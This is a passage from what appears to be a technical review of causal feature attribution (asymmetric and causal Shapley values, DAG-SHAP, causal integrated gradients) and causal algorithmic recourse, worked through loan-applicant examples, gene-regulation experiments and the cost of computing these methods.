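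That is a plausible finding about incomes, but it does not show that the network uses sex. Conditional expectations depend only on the model's outputs for people like those in the data. If a network produced the same outputs from the other inputs alone, sex would still get the same score. For the same reason, asymmetric values cannot distinguish the card model from the salary model.

Frye and colleagues also consider the opposite restriction, which puts effects before causes and favours immediate causes. They use a version of it to test for discrimination. Suppose people accept that sex may affect a decision through working hours, but not in any other way. If working hours always come before sex, sex receives credit only for what working hours leave unexplained.

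### A causal link of zero strength

Restricting the orders has an awkward consequence, which *Causal Shapley Values* demonstrates with the "exclusive or" function. The output is 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is ½. For a case with an output of 1, learning either input alone leaves the expected output at ½, and learning the other then raises it to 1. Each input comes last in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of ¼.

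Adding a zero-strength arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ leaves the data and the model unchanged. But asymmetric values then allow only the order with $X_1$ first, so the scores change from (¼, ¼) to (0, ½). An arrow in a causal graph means only that an effect is possible, so an analyst can add one as a precaution without claiming anything false, yet it can move all of the credit to one input. Here the credit goes to $X_2$, the supposed effect, whereas an analyst looking for root causes would want it to go to $X_1$.

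*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) traces this to how inputs interact. When two inputs carry overlapping information, they predict less together than the sum of what each predicts alone. Inputs can also predict more together than that sum, as in the exclusive-or example. Asymmetric values assign the difference, negative or positive, to the input that comes later. Putting causes first therefore gives them more credit when information overlaps, but less when the inputs are informative mainly in combination.

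The problem also arises with real causal links. In one of their examples, $X_1$ and $Y$ are independent and have the same normal distribution, $X_2=X_1+2Y$, and the target is $(X_1+X_2)^2$. Substituting for $X_2$ gives $(2X_1+2Y)^2$, so the root cause $X_1$ and the disturbance $Y$ matter equally. But learning $X_1$ first removes only a quarter of the target's variance, so $X_2$ gets the other three quarters of the credit. This could mislead an engineer who is tracing poor mobile reception back through signal quality and network load to a base station's configuration.

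Kelen and colleagues suggest using generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each input, and prove that asymmetric values behave as intended on these models under a certain condition. This is reasonable advice for someone who has not yet chosen a model, but it is less useful for explaining a black box that already exists.

### Setting the inputs instead of observing them

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps all the orders and changes the value function:

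$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Here we imagine setting the inputs in $S$ and letting the remaining inputs respond as the causal graph predicts. With the card model, setting the salary to +1 gives the applicant a card, so the expected output rises from 0 to 1. Setting the card to +1 has the same result. Whichever input we set first gets all the credit, so each averages ½ over the two orders. With the salary model, setting the salary still raises the output to 1, but setting the card doesn't change it, because getting a card doesn't raise an applicant's salary. The salary therefore gets 1 in both orders, and the card gets 0.

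| Score | Card model: salary, card | Salary model: salary, card |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Asymmetric | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Causal | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |

The conditional and asymmetric rows are the same for both models. Causal scores can distinguish the models because setting the card creates hypothetical low earners with premium cards, and the models' predictions for these people differ. The bank's records contain no such people, so causal scores, like marginal scores, can depend on the model's predictions for unfamiliar cases.

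The causal score of ½ for the salary under the card model may also surprise someone who knows that the model ignores the salary. *Causal Shapley Values* deals with this by splitting each contribution in two. Suppose we have already set the inputs in $S$ and now set input $i$, with the inputs in $R$ still to come. The direct effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr]$$

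and the indirect effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S,x_i)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\bigr]$$

The direct effect is the change in the model's output when one input takes a new value and nothing else about the applicant changes. The indirect effect is the further change once the applicant's other characteristics have responded. Under the card model, the salary's ½ is entirely indirect and the card's ½ is entirely direct. Splitting conditional and asymmetric scores in a similar way recovers the distinction that their totals lose. For example, the salary's asymmetric score of 1 is entirely indirect under the card model and entirely direct under the salary model.

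The applicant whom the bank refused for having a total of $200,000 is a less extreme example. The total is the salary plus five times the balance, and each applicant's balance consists of 30% of their salary, which they saved, and a gift. Suppose the average applicant earns $80,000 and receives a gift of $4,000, so the average balance is $28,000 and the average total is $220,000. This applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, so their total is $20,000 below average.

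If we set the salary first, the total falls by $5,000 directly. The expected balance also falls by $1,500, which the bank multiplies by five, lowering the total indirectly by another $7,500. The balance accounts for the remaining $7,500, which comes from the smaller gift. If we set the balance first, it accounts for $15,000 and the salary for only $5,000, because the balance is already fixed when the salary changes. Causal scores average the results from the two orders, while asymmetric scores use only the order that starts with the salary.

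| Score | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −$5,000 | −$15,000 |
| Causal | −$8,750 | −$11,250 |
| Asymmetric | −$12,500 | −$7,500 |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. The marginal row shows the applicant how the bank's formula responded to each entry on the form. The asymmetric row attributes everything that followed from the salary to the salary, and only the shortfall in gifts to the balance. The causal row is a compromise between two orders of events, which makes it harder to explain to an applicant.

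### Four explanations for one correlation

The credit each input receives depends on the direction of the arrows as well as their presence. *Causal Shapley Values* considers a linear model that uses one of two correlated inputs and ignores the other. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores were 0.4 for the unused input and 0.6 for the used one. The causal scores match the conditional scores if the unused input causes the used one, as when the season affects the temperature and a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. They also match if the two inputs affect each other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do.

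If the used input causes the unused one, as when a model predicts hotel bookings from the season and ignores the temperature, the scores change to 0 for the unused input and 1 for the used one. The scores are the same if an unrecorded third factor, such as a genetic predisposition, causes both inputs. In both cases, setting the unused input would not change the used one. Conditional scores cannot reflect these differences because the data look the same in all four cases.

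Few people could draw a complete causal graph for a real dataset, so *Causal Shapley Values* uses a partial causal order instead. The analyst sorts the inputs into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the inputs in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. If all the inputs are in one group, the causal scores equal the marginal ones when there is a hidden common cause, and the conditional ones when the inputs affect each other. Applying either standard version to correlated inputs therefore gives the same scores as making one of these causal assumptions. Neither assumption suits a bank where salaries affect balances but not the reverse.

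The paper's real example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date, season and weather. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December. The temperature was about 13°C on both days, which is cool for October but mild for December. The marginal scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, so the two explanations were nearly the same. The asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to season, and the causal scores gave substantial credit to both season and temperature.

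*Causal Shapley Values* argues for the causal account because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal for the circumstances. This claim is about what readers find natural, so it supports the plausibility of the scores more than their accuracy. The paper recommends user studies to test this claim. It also acknowledges that asymmetric scores may be better when events have a clear order in time, since people often blame the root cause then.

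### Credit for arrows

Part of the difficulty comes from giving each input a single number. The Shapley Flow method instead gives credit to the graph's arrows, including those that run into the model's output. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley Flow's main rule as a kind of conservation. If we cut the graph between the original causes and the output, the credit on the arrows that cross the cut must add up to the change in the prediction.

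This rule determines the credit on each arrow in the bank example. The card model does not use the salary directly, so the arrow from salary to output carries 0. The arrows crossing a cut just before the output must carry 1 in total, so the arrow from card to output carries 1. The arrows crossing a cut just after the salary must also carry 1 in total, so the arrow from salary to card carries 1. With the salary model, the direct arrow from salary to output carries 1 and the other arrows carry 0. The arrows therefore show both the root cause and the input that the model uses.

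Sun and colleagues object that the credits in Shapley Flow do not add up across inputs. In the card model, the salary and the card each have an outgoing arrow worth 1, for a total of 2, but the prediction is only 1 above average. This matters to someone who wants one list of scores that add up, but a reader of the diagram can choose a cut. Sun and colleagues also object that only inputs without causes can contribute anything new in this method, whereas a bank balance, for example, contains gifts as well as savings from the salary. An analyst could presumably avoid this problem by adding gifts to the graph as a separate cause.

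DAG-SHAP intervenes on one arrow at a time. For example, intervening on salary → card sets the salary that the card depends on without changing the salary that the model receives directly. An arrow's score is its average contribution over all orders in which every arrow into an input comes before any arrow out of it. An input's score is the sum of the scores on its outgoing arrows.

The three arrows, salary → card, salary → output and card → output, have three permitted orders. Under the card model, salary → card raises the output by 1 in all of them, and card → output adds nothing afterwards. Under the salary model, salary → output receives the 1 instead. The arrow scores differ, but adding them up gives the salary 1 and the card 0 in both models, so anyone using the method to inspect a model should look at the individual arrows first.

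DAG-SHAP handles interacting inputs better than asymmetric values do. Asymmetric values always place a cause before its effects, so the cause can never receive credit for acting in combination with them. In DAG-SHAP, the arrow from a cause to the output may come after the arrow from its effect to the output. This reduces the problem with zero-strength links but does not remove it. In the exclusive-or example, the arrow from $X_1$ to the output comes last in one of the three permitted orders, and the arrow from $X_2$ comes last in the other two. Adding the zero-strength link therefore changes the scores from (¼, ¼) to (⅙, ⅓), compared with (0, ½) for asymmetric values.

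Sun and colleagues compare eight methods on four properties: scores follow causal effects, scores add up, a cause can share credit with its effects, and an input receives credit only for what it contributes itself. They find that only DAG-SHAP has all four. They argue that causal Shapley values do not properly follow causal effects, because the method sometimes sets an effect to its observed value without setting its cause. But an intervention means setting a variable regardless of its usual causes, and a bank could send a premium card to a low earner. Whether the card should get credit for influence that comes from the salary depends on the question, so the comparison is better read as a description of DAG-SHAP's aims than as evidence that it is more accurate.

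The paper explains more clearly why these scores differ from average causal effects. Suppose each extra unit of body mass index raises the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point on average, and each lost hour of sleep raises it by two. For someone whose body mass index is five units higher than a reference person's and who sleeps two hours less, the average effects add up to an increase of nine points. The model might predict an increase of eleven because the two factors reinforce each other in this person. An attribution has to divide all eleven points between body mass index and sleep, but the average effects don't determine how to divide the extra two.

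### Causal integrated gradients

Methods based on Shapley values become slow with many inputs. Integrated gradients, a common alternative for neural networks, start from a baseline input $b$ and move in a straight line to the actual input $x$. At each small step, the method records how much the change in each input changes the output. If $\gamma_i(\alpha)$ is the value of input $i$ after a fraction $\alpha$ of the journey, its score is

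$$R_i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

and the scores add up to $F(x)-F(b)$. This requires the model's gradients, so it does not work for a model that people can only query.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, add a causal graph. They treat each input as the sum of a part that its causes predict and a remainder:

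$$\gamma_i=c_i(\text{causes of } i)+h_i(\alpha)$$

In practice, they train a separate model to estimate each $c_i$ from the data. The score of an input then has a direct and an indirect term:

$$R_i=\int_0^1 g_i\,h_i'\,d\alpha+\sum_{j}\int_0^1 g_j\,s_{ij}\,\gamma_i'\,d\alpha$$

The sum runs over the inputs $j$ that $i$ directly causes. At each point on the path, $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to input $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is how strongly input $j$ responds to $i$. $\gamma_i'$ is the rate of change of input $i$, and $h_i'$ is the part of that rate that the input's causes do not explain. The calculation still evaluates the model at points on the straight line from $b$ to $x$, and the graph only changes how it divides the credit at each point.

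For the refused applicant, with the average applicant as the baseline, the salary's direct term is −$5,000. Its indirect term is five times 0.3 times −$5,000, or −$7,500, so the salary's total score is −$12,500. The balance's score covers only the part that the salary doesn't explain, which is five times the $1,500 shortfall in gifts, or −$7,500. Both scores match the asymmetric ones.

The formula follows effects across only one arrow between inputs. In a chain $X_1\rightarrow X_2\rightarrow X_3$ where the model uses only $X_3$, $X_2$ receives all of the inherited credit and the root cause, $X_1$, receives none. Michiels and colleagues therefore also provide a version that follows two arrows.

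### An unused input with all the credit

Ordinary integrated gradients give a score of zero to any input the model does not use, but the causal version can give such an input credit. In the card model, with both inputs treated as continuous and a baseline of zero, it gives a score of 1 to the salary, which the model does not use, and 0 to the card, the only input the model uses. Michiels and colleagues say they credit unused inputs deliberately, to find causes further upstream.

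Michiels and colleagues also think it is correct to give no credit to an input that its causes fully determine. They illustrate this with a model that uses two inputs equally, one of which is an exact consequence of the other. In the bank example, this model is the average of the card model and the salary model. Causal Shapley values would give ¾ of the credit to the salary and ¼ to the card, while causal integrated gradients give it all to the salary. The totals are unsuitable for checking whether a model relies on a forbidden input, and they say the method is not meant for debugging a particular model. The direct terms alone are also unsafe for this check, because the card's direct term is zero too.

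### Tests against known causal effects

To test the method, Michiels and colleagues generated random causal graphs with between 100 and 1,000 inputs and trained a linear model on data from each. For each input, they calculated how the model's expected output would change if someone set that input to its actual value instead of its baseline value. They held the other root inputs, those without causes in the graph, at their actual values. They then checked how closely each method's ranking of the inputs matched the ranking by causal effect.

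On root inputs, causal integrated gradients matched the true ranking almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values came close. Conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Causal integrated gradients also did better when the test included every input. Both causal methods were given the true equations in the main test, but causal integrated gradients did nearly as well when given only the graph, with the equations learned from data.

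The choice of benchmark explains part of this result. A root input's effect on the output includes its effects through other inputs, which ordinary integrated gradients are not designed to measure. For inputs that have causes, the benchmark doesn't fit the new method very well either. Under the card model, setting the salary and setting the card each change the output by 1, but causal integrated gradients give the card no credit. The comparison with causal Shapley values is also less informative for the largest graphs, because Michiels and colleagues cut the number of sampled orders from ten to four for graphs with 464 or more inputs to keep the running time manageable.

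The experiments on genes are closer to the method's intended use. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off, and biologists often want to find the ones responsible for a change in a cell. A model that predicts the change may rely on the genes these factors control, whose activity is easier to detect. Michiels and colleagues simulated cells with 2,548 genes, including 48 transcription factors, and trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed. They knew which factors drove development because they had the regulatory network behind the simulation. Causal integrated gradients ranked these factors higher than did any of the seven existing methods tested, and the version that follows two arrows did best.

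The researchers then used real blood cells, some of which had received interferon-β, a signalling protein of the immune system. A neural network used the activity of 6,941 genes to predict which cells had received the protein. No true causal graph exists for these cells, so the researchers built one from OmniPath, a database of published findings about gene regulation. They dropped poorly supported links and removed another 399 to eliminate cycles, which left 11,737 links.

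A separate program, SCENIC, identified the transcription factors that responded to the treatment. Causal integrated gradients ranked these factors above other genes more clearly than ordinary integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, with a statistic for this separation two to three times as large. The top five to ten genes from the other two methods included no more of these factors than expected by chance.

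The other two methods were better at finding genes whose activity differed most between treated and untreated cells. Michiels and colleagues reasonably suggest that regulators seldom show large differences themselves, so which method does best depends on which genes it is meant to find. A method that moves credit towards the start of a graph will also tend to favour transcription factors, because databases of gene regulation place them there. Michiels and colleagues respond that their simulated scores follow each cell's actual stage of development, which a fixed preference for certain genes could not do. This rules out a fixed preference as the full explanation, but it does not show how much of the improvement on real cells came from the neural network and how much from OmniPath.

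### The cost of the calculations

An exact Shapley value requires $v(S)$ for every set of inputs, and $M$ inputs have $2^M$ sets, which is about a thousand for ten inputs and a billion for thirty. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) present *shapr*, a software package that computes conditional, asymmetric and causal values, and handles larger problems by sampling some of the sets. They report that better sampling and weighting can match the accuracy of the standard approach with 5% to 50% as many sets. But each set still requires an estimate of how the absent inputs depend on the present ones, an estimate that marginal values don't need.

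Causal integrated gradients avoid the sets. With a fixed number of steps, the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the graph has few arrows, and with the square of that number if nearly every input affects every other. The gene graphs averaged about three arrows per gene. Explaining 5,090 blood cells took 3.8 hours, including 1.8 hours to learn how the genes affect each other, which only has to be done once. Explaining the simulated cells took about 29 minutes with the most elaborate version of the method and five with the simplest. Michiels and colleagues considered conditional and causal Shapley values infeasible to compute for either dataset.

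Asymmetric values can also be faster to compute than ordinary ones, because they require fewer orders. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove this in *Beyond Shapley* for data in which one input affects all the others, which have no other connection to each other, a structure called Naive Bayes. Computing ordinary conditional Shapley values for such data is #P-hard, even if the model uses only one input. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of counting problems, and computer scientists believe that many of these have no fast solution.

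If the same structure serves as the causal graph, every permitted order starts with the common cause, so its score is $v(\{\text{cause}\})-v(\varnothing)$. Once its value is known, the other inputs are independent of each other, so their asymmetric values equal ordinary Shapley values for independent inputs. Those can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees and some other models, so asymmetric values can be too. For neural networks, computing asymmetric values remains intractable because even the independent case is too hard.

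The theorem covers a very simple graph and requires the arrows of the statistical model to be causal, which Companeetz and colleagues acknowledge is often only a simplification. For other graphs shaped like trees, they save time by grouping the orders of the inputs. Two orders give an input the same contribution if the same set of inputs comes before it, so the program needs to calculate that contribution only once. In a benchmark network called Child, which they simplified by removing some arrows, grouping reduced about 741 billion permitted orders to around 2,000 groups per input, and the program found all the groups in less than a second.

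For graphs with many more connections, even the number of groups can become too large, and the remaining option is to sample permitted orders at random. On the Child network, generating 1,000 sampled orders took about a second, and the resulting scores had an average relative error of around 8%. The relative errors were largest for inputs whose true scores were close to zero.

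## How does a causal graph change advice on obtaining a different decision?

Attributions divide up a decision that a model has already made. A refused applicant often has a more practical concern, which is how to get a different decision next time. Researchers call advice on this algorithmic recourse, and much of it starts from a counterfactual explanation. For an input $x$ and a model $h$, a program searches for the nearest input with a different prediction:

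$$x^{*}=\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\mathrm{dist}(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x')\neq h(x)$$

Which input counts as "nearest" depends on how distance is measured. Karimi and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's range in the data, so that changes in dollars and years are comparable, and add the results. For the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, a balance of $30,000 is nearer on this scale than a salary of $100,000.

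Advising an applicant to meet either target assumes that they can change one entry while everything else stays the same. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the listed inputs leads to exactly the predicted record only if those inputs do not affect any others. Salary affects savings, because people save part of what they earn.

### A smaller pay rise

With a structural causal model, a program can calculate what a pay rise would do to this applicant in three steps.

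It starts by inferring the noise, the part of the balance that the salary doesn't explain. Here that is the $2,500 gift, because the rest of the balance is savings, at 30% of salary. Next, it intervenes by setting the salary to $75,000 + δ, and leaves the equation for the balance in place. Finally, it recomputes the balance from the new salary and the old noise:

$$\text{balance}=0.3\,(75{,}000+\delta)+2{,}500=25{,}000+0.3\,\delta$$

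The bank adds the salary to five times the balance, so its total is now $200{,}000+\delta+5\times0.3\,\delta=200{,}000+2.5\,\delta$. This reaches $225,000 when δ is $10,000. A salary of $85,000 is therefore enough, because it also raises the balance to $28,000. The ordinary search gave a required salary increase of $25,000 because it ignored the extra savings.

The search for advice then looks for the cheapest action instead of the nearest record:

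$$a^{*}=\underset{a}{\arg\min}\;\mathrm{cost}(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_a)\neq h(x)$$

where $x_a$ is the applicant's record after action $a$ has had all its effects. Karimi and colleagues charge only for the inputs that the person acts on, so the additional $3,000 of savings is free. On their scale, the $10,000 pay rise costs about half as much as adding $5,000 to the balance. An applicant with a generous relative might well disagree. The equation also says nothing about time, and the savings from a pay rise take a while to build up.

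Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit records, using causal equations that they estimated by linear regression. The model classified one 32-year-old man as a risky borrower for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The advice from the ordinary search was to wait until he was 38. The advice from the causal search was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would shorten the loan to 22 months, and following it would take 42% less effort. Over 50 refused people, the ordinary advice required an average of 39% more effort than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

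If an action recommended by the ordinary search works, the causal search can choose it too, so its choice can't require more measured effort. The percentages show how much effort the graph could save people if the fitted equations were true and the measure matched their actual effort.

### When the ordinary advice falls short

An action can also have effects that work against the person's goal. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a better rice yield and learn from a counterfactual that higher ground would help. But if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, moving the paddy uphill may not change the predicted yield.

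Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which a lender requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit of money. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 is 0.5 short, so the ordinary advice is to earn 0.5 more. But if people spend a fraction $\alpha$ of any extra income, the applicant needs a rise of $0.5/(1-\alpha)$. An applicant who spends half of any extra income needs to earn 1 more, and would still be 0.25 short after following the ordinary advice. If they spend all of it, no pay rise is enough.

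The form of the action can change the decision too. Karimi and colleagues also allow additive interventions, which add an amount to a variable and leave the graph's arrows in place, because people who borrow from relatives don't normally stop saving. Suppose the first applicant gets a pay rise of $5,000 and $2,500 from a relative. If the program fixes the balance at $27,500, the total is $217,500 and the bank refuses. If it instead adds the $2,500 to a balance that the pay rise has already increased by $1,500, the total is $225,000 and the bank lends.

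A graph also helps to separate the features people can act on from those that can only change as a result. Nobody can directly set their credit score, but it may rise after they increase their salary or savings. A program that froze the score would leave out this effect. But race has to stay fixed whatever the person does, so Karimi and colleagues also rule out actions on anything that causes it, such as birthplace.

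All these calculations assume that the applicant's noise is the same in both applications. Plečko and colleagues question this with the example of a student who fails an exam and attends office hours before the resit. The student's ability probably stays the same, but sleep and stress may change. Likewise, if the loan applicant has spent the $2,500 gift before the second application, a salary of $85,000 brings the total to only $212,500. Plečko and colleagues treat the two sets of unobserved conditions as related but not identical. They show how to estimate the relation from records of the same people before and after they act, which lenders would need to keep.

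Errors in the equations can also make advice ineffective (*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, 2020). The aim of *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) is to find actions that work under several plausible graphs.

### Causal constraints on the search

A program can use causal knowledge without a complete set of equations. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, keep the search for a nearby record but change the distance:

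$$\sum_{u}\mathrm{dist}(x'_u,x_u)+\sum_{v}\mathrm{dist}\bigl(x'_v,\;f_v(\text{new values of the causes of }v)\bigr)$$

The first sum compares each input that has no known causes with its original value. The second compares each of the other inputs with the average value expected from its causes after the change. A higher salary with an unchanged balance therefore counts as less plausible than a higher salary with a higher balance.

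This distance measures whether the record makes sense for somebody, but the applicant might not end up with it. With the average gift of $4,000 from the earlier comparison, a salary of $82,000 would give a predicted balance of $28,600 and a total of exactly $225,000. But the refused applicant received only $2,500, so at that salary their balance would be $27,100 and the bank would refuse them again. The three-step calculation avoids this mistake because it keeps each person's noise.

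An analyst often knows only that one input can't fall, or that two inputs rise together. Mahajan and colleagues penalize suggested changes that violate such facts. On US census data, they required that no change make a person younger and that any increase in education come with an increase in age. They selected the records so that high earners tended to be young, which made lowering a person's age an easy way to change their prediction.

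They compared their methods with CEM, an existing method that favours counterfactuals resembling the training data. Every method always achieved the desired prediction, but CEM scored only about 40% for respecting the constraints on the census data and on simulated data about grape growing, and zero on a small artificial dataset. The methods with causal constraints did better on all three, as expected, since they had been trained to respect the constraints that the test measured. CEM's low scores are more useful because they show that a counterfactual can resemble the training data and still break causal constraints. Many people in the data may have a master's degree at the applicant's age, but this doesn't mean the applicant can get one without growing older.

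Mahajan and colleagues also trained a program on yes-or-no judgements of whether its counterfactuals were feasible. With 100 judgements, nearly 80% of its counterfactuals satisfied the rule about age. The rule was fixed and simple, so the experiment doesn't show how well the program would learn from real users, who might disagree or change their minds.

### Advice in familiar terms

Knowledge can also come from the user, as a list of the inputs they understand. Jeyasothy and colleagues apply their general scheme to counterfactuals in a method called KICE. If $E$ is the set of familiar inputs and $\bar E$ the set of all others, KICE minimises

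$$\lVert x-e\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert x-e\rVert^2_{\bar E}$$

over all records $e$ with a different prediction. The first term is the squared distance from the person's record, and the second counts the changes to unfamiliar inputs again, with a weight of $\lambda$. A weight of zero gives the ordinary nearest counterfactual. KICE only queries the model, generating random records in a growing ellipse around $x$ until one of them has a different prediction. The ellipse is narrower in the unfamiliar directions, so the search goes further in the familiar ones.

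Jeyasothy and colleagues compared KICE with the ordinary search and a search that could change only familiar inputs. The table gives the average squared distances, with the part due to unfamiliar inputs in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary search | KICE | Familiar inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.32 (0.14) | 0.42 (0.08) | 1.48 (0) |
| Boston house prices | 1.48 (0.70) | 1.72 (0.13) | 2.26 (0) |
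| Breast cancer | 8.82 (7.27) | 10.74 (1.25) | 22.42 (0) |

On the breast cancer data, KICE increased the squared distance by 22% and cut the unfamiliar part by 83%. The strict search more than doubled the distance and found no counterfactual for 11% of the test cases. On the half-moons data, it found none for 20%. The averages exclude these cases, so they make the strict search look better than it is.

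No users took part in the experiment. The researchers trained a shallow decision tree on each dataset and treated the inputs it used as the familiar ones. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset to get interesting results. The experiment therefore measures what is lost by avoiding certain inputs, but not whether anyone understands the resulting advice better.

A knowledge penalty is less dangerous here than in a surrogate, where it can favour a model that imitates the black box badly, because every counterfactual from KICE changes the prediction. The counterfactual can still mislead readers about which features matter. Suppose the loan applicant understands salaries but not how the bank assesses balances, and KICE measures distance in dollars. With $\lambda=0$, it suggests raising the salary by about $960 and the balance by about $4,810. With $\lambda=24$, it suggests raising them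 by $12,500 and $2,500. Both would change the decision, but a reader of the second might conclude that the decision depends mostly on salary, when a dollar of balance counts five times as much as a dollar of salary.

The list of familiar inputs also lacks causal information. A pay rise of $12,500 would by itself add $3,750 to the balance, which is more than the increase KICE suggests.

### Getting accepted or becoming qualified

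A top-up from a friend would get the applicant the loan without making repayment any more likely. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops might get an infected visitor past the model, but they wouldn't cure the infection.

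The causal search of Karimi and colleagues doesn't prevent this. It accounts for how inputs affect each other, but still aims only to change the prediction. König and colleagues add the real outcome to the causal model and replace the condition on the search:

$$\underset{a}{\arg\min}\;\mathrm{cost}(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{good outcome}\mid x,\,do(a))\geq\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the required chance of success, such as 95%. Only actions on causes of the outcome can raise the chance of success, so the advice no longer includes adding to the bank balance. If a 95% chance of repayment requires a salary of $95,000, the applicant should aim for that salary, even though the bank would lend at $85,000.

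Improvement does not automatically bring acceptance, because the model may fail to recognise it. König and colleagues give a guarantee for models whose average score after an action equals the true chance of a good outcome. Suppose the model accepts everyone with a score above $t$, and let $\eta$ be the proportion of people it accepts after they act. Those it accepts score at most 1 and the rest score at most $t$, so the average score $\gamma$ is at most $\eta+(1-\eta)t$. Rearranging gives

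$$\eta\geq\frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ and $t=0.5$, the model accepts at least 90% of them.

The researchers tested the three kinds of advice on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In three of the datasets, some inputs were effects of the outcome that people could easily change, and both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse produced improvement rates close to zero. When the model predicted programming skill, both methods recommended only changes to a person's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as adding contributions. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or work experience. In the fourth dataset, every input was a cause of the outcome, and causal recourse improved the outcome for about half of the people, in line with the model's acceptance threshold of 0.5.

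Improvement took more effort, as expected, since earning a degree is harder than adding activity to a GitHub page. Its recommendations kept working when the researchers trained other models of similar accuracy on the same data, whereas those models often rejected people who had followed the easier advice. These results assume correct causal knowledge, which was available in the simulations but which a real employer would have to find.

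An applicant might reasonably prefer the easier route, especially if the model is unfair. König and colleagues acknowledge that deceiving a model isn't always wrong. They also distinguish improving one's prospects from contesting a decision. Suppose an event turns someone away because its model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated may be medically sound, but it hides the reason for the refusal. An ordinary counterfactual that changes only the country would reveal that reason, even though nobody can change where they come from.

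### When many people follow the advice

Low-effort ways to get accepted can also stop working because people use them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an organisation retrains its model on data that include people who followed its advice.

Suppose 100 loan applicants have high balances and 90 of them would repay, while another 100 have low balances and 40 would repay. The bank lends to any group with a repayment rate of at least 70%, so it accepts the first group and advises the second to raise their balances. All 100 do so by borrowing from relatives, which leaves their repayment rate at 40%. Now all 200 applicants have high balances, but only 130 (65%) would repay. A retrained model that uses only balances rejects everyone, including the 90 reliable borrowers whom the old model would have accepted. If the second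 group had instead found better-paid work and raised its repayment rate to 90%, the retrained model would have accepted all 200.

The 2025 paper proves that advice survives retraining if, given a person's new record, knowing which advice they followed would not help the model predict their outcome. Borrowing to raise a balance breaks this condition, because a high balance means something different for a person who has just borrowed the money. Advice that doesn't recommend such a change can also break it if the choice of advice depends on inputs that are effects of the outcome. In the experiments, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse often failed after retraining, while improvement-focused advice remained valid in a wide range of simulated settings.

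Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulate a cycle in which a lender trains a linear scoring model, people take the actions that raise their scores most for the effort, and the lender retrains. The lender aims for a stable model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. The researchers used a simulated loan dataset with seven inputs, and the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, which they condensed to six inputs.

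On the Taiwan data, the model stopped changing within a few rounds of retraining, however strongly people responded. On the simulated loans, it stabilized only when responses were fairly weak, and it kept changing at the three strongest settings. The mathematical guarantee of stability covered only responses hundreds of millions of times weaker than those settings. In both datasets, the more strongly people responded, the worse a model trained without accounting for their responses did compared with the stable one.

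The simulations also show why a lender can't predict people's new records from the advice alone. In one setting, people couldn't act directly on their savings or, in the Taiwan data, their credit limit. Both still changed substantially because people acted on inputs further up the causal graph.

The Taiwan results are weaker evidence about actual borrowers than the 30,000 records might suggest. Avasarala and colleagues generated the outcomes with a logistic regression, also used regression to estimate the strength of the causal links, and calculated how each client would respond.

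## What happens when the causal graph is wrong?

Causal attributions and causal advice both depend on a graph that somebody has to supply. Analysts can ask experts to draw one, copy it from published research, or have an algorithm or a language model propose it. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests getting the graph from experts, language models and, for computer systems, the record of which service calls which. It describes language models as an inexpensive source, but none of its experiments uses a graph from one.

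Michiels and colleagues took the graph for their blood-cell data from the OmniPath database. OmniPath isn't specific to any dataset, so it may contain links that are inactive in the cells under study. It also omits links that nobody has published.

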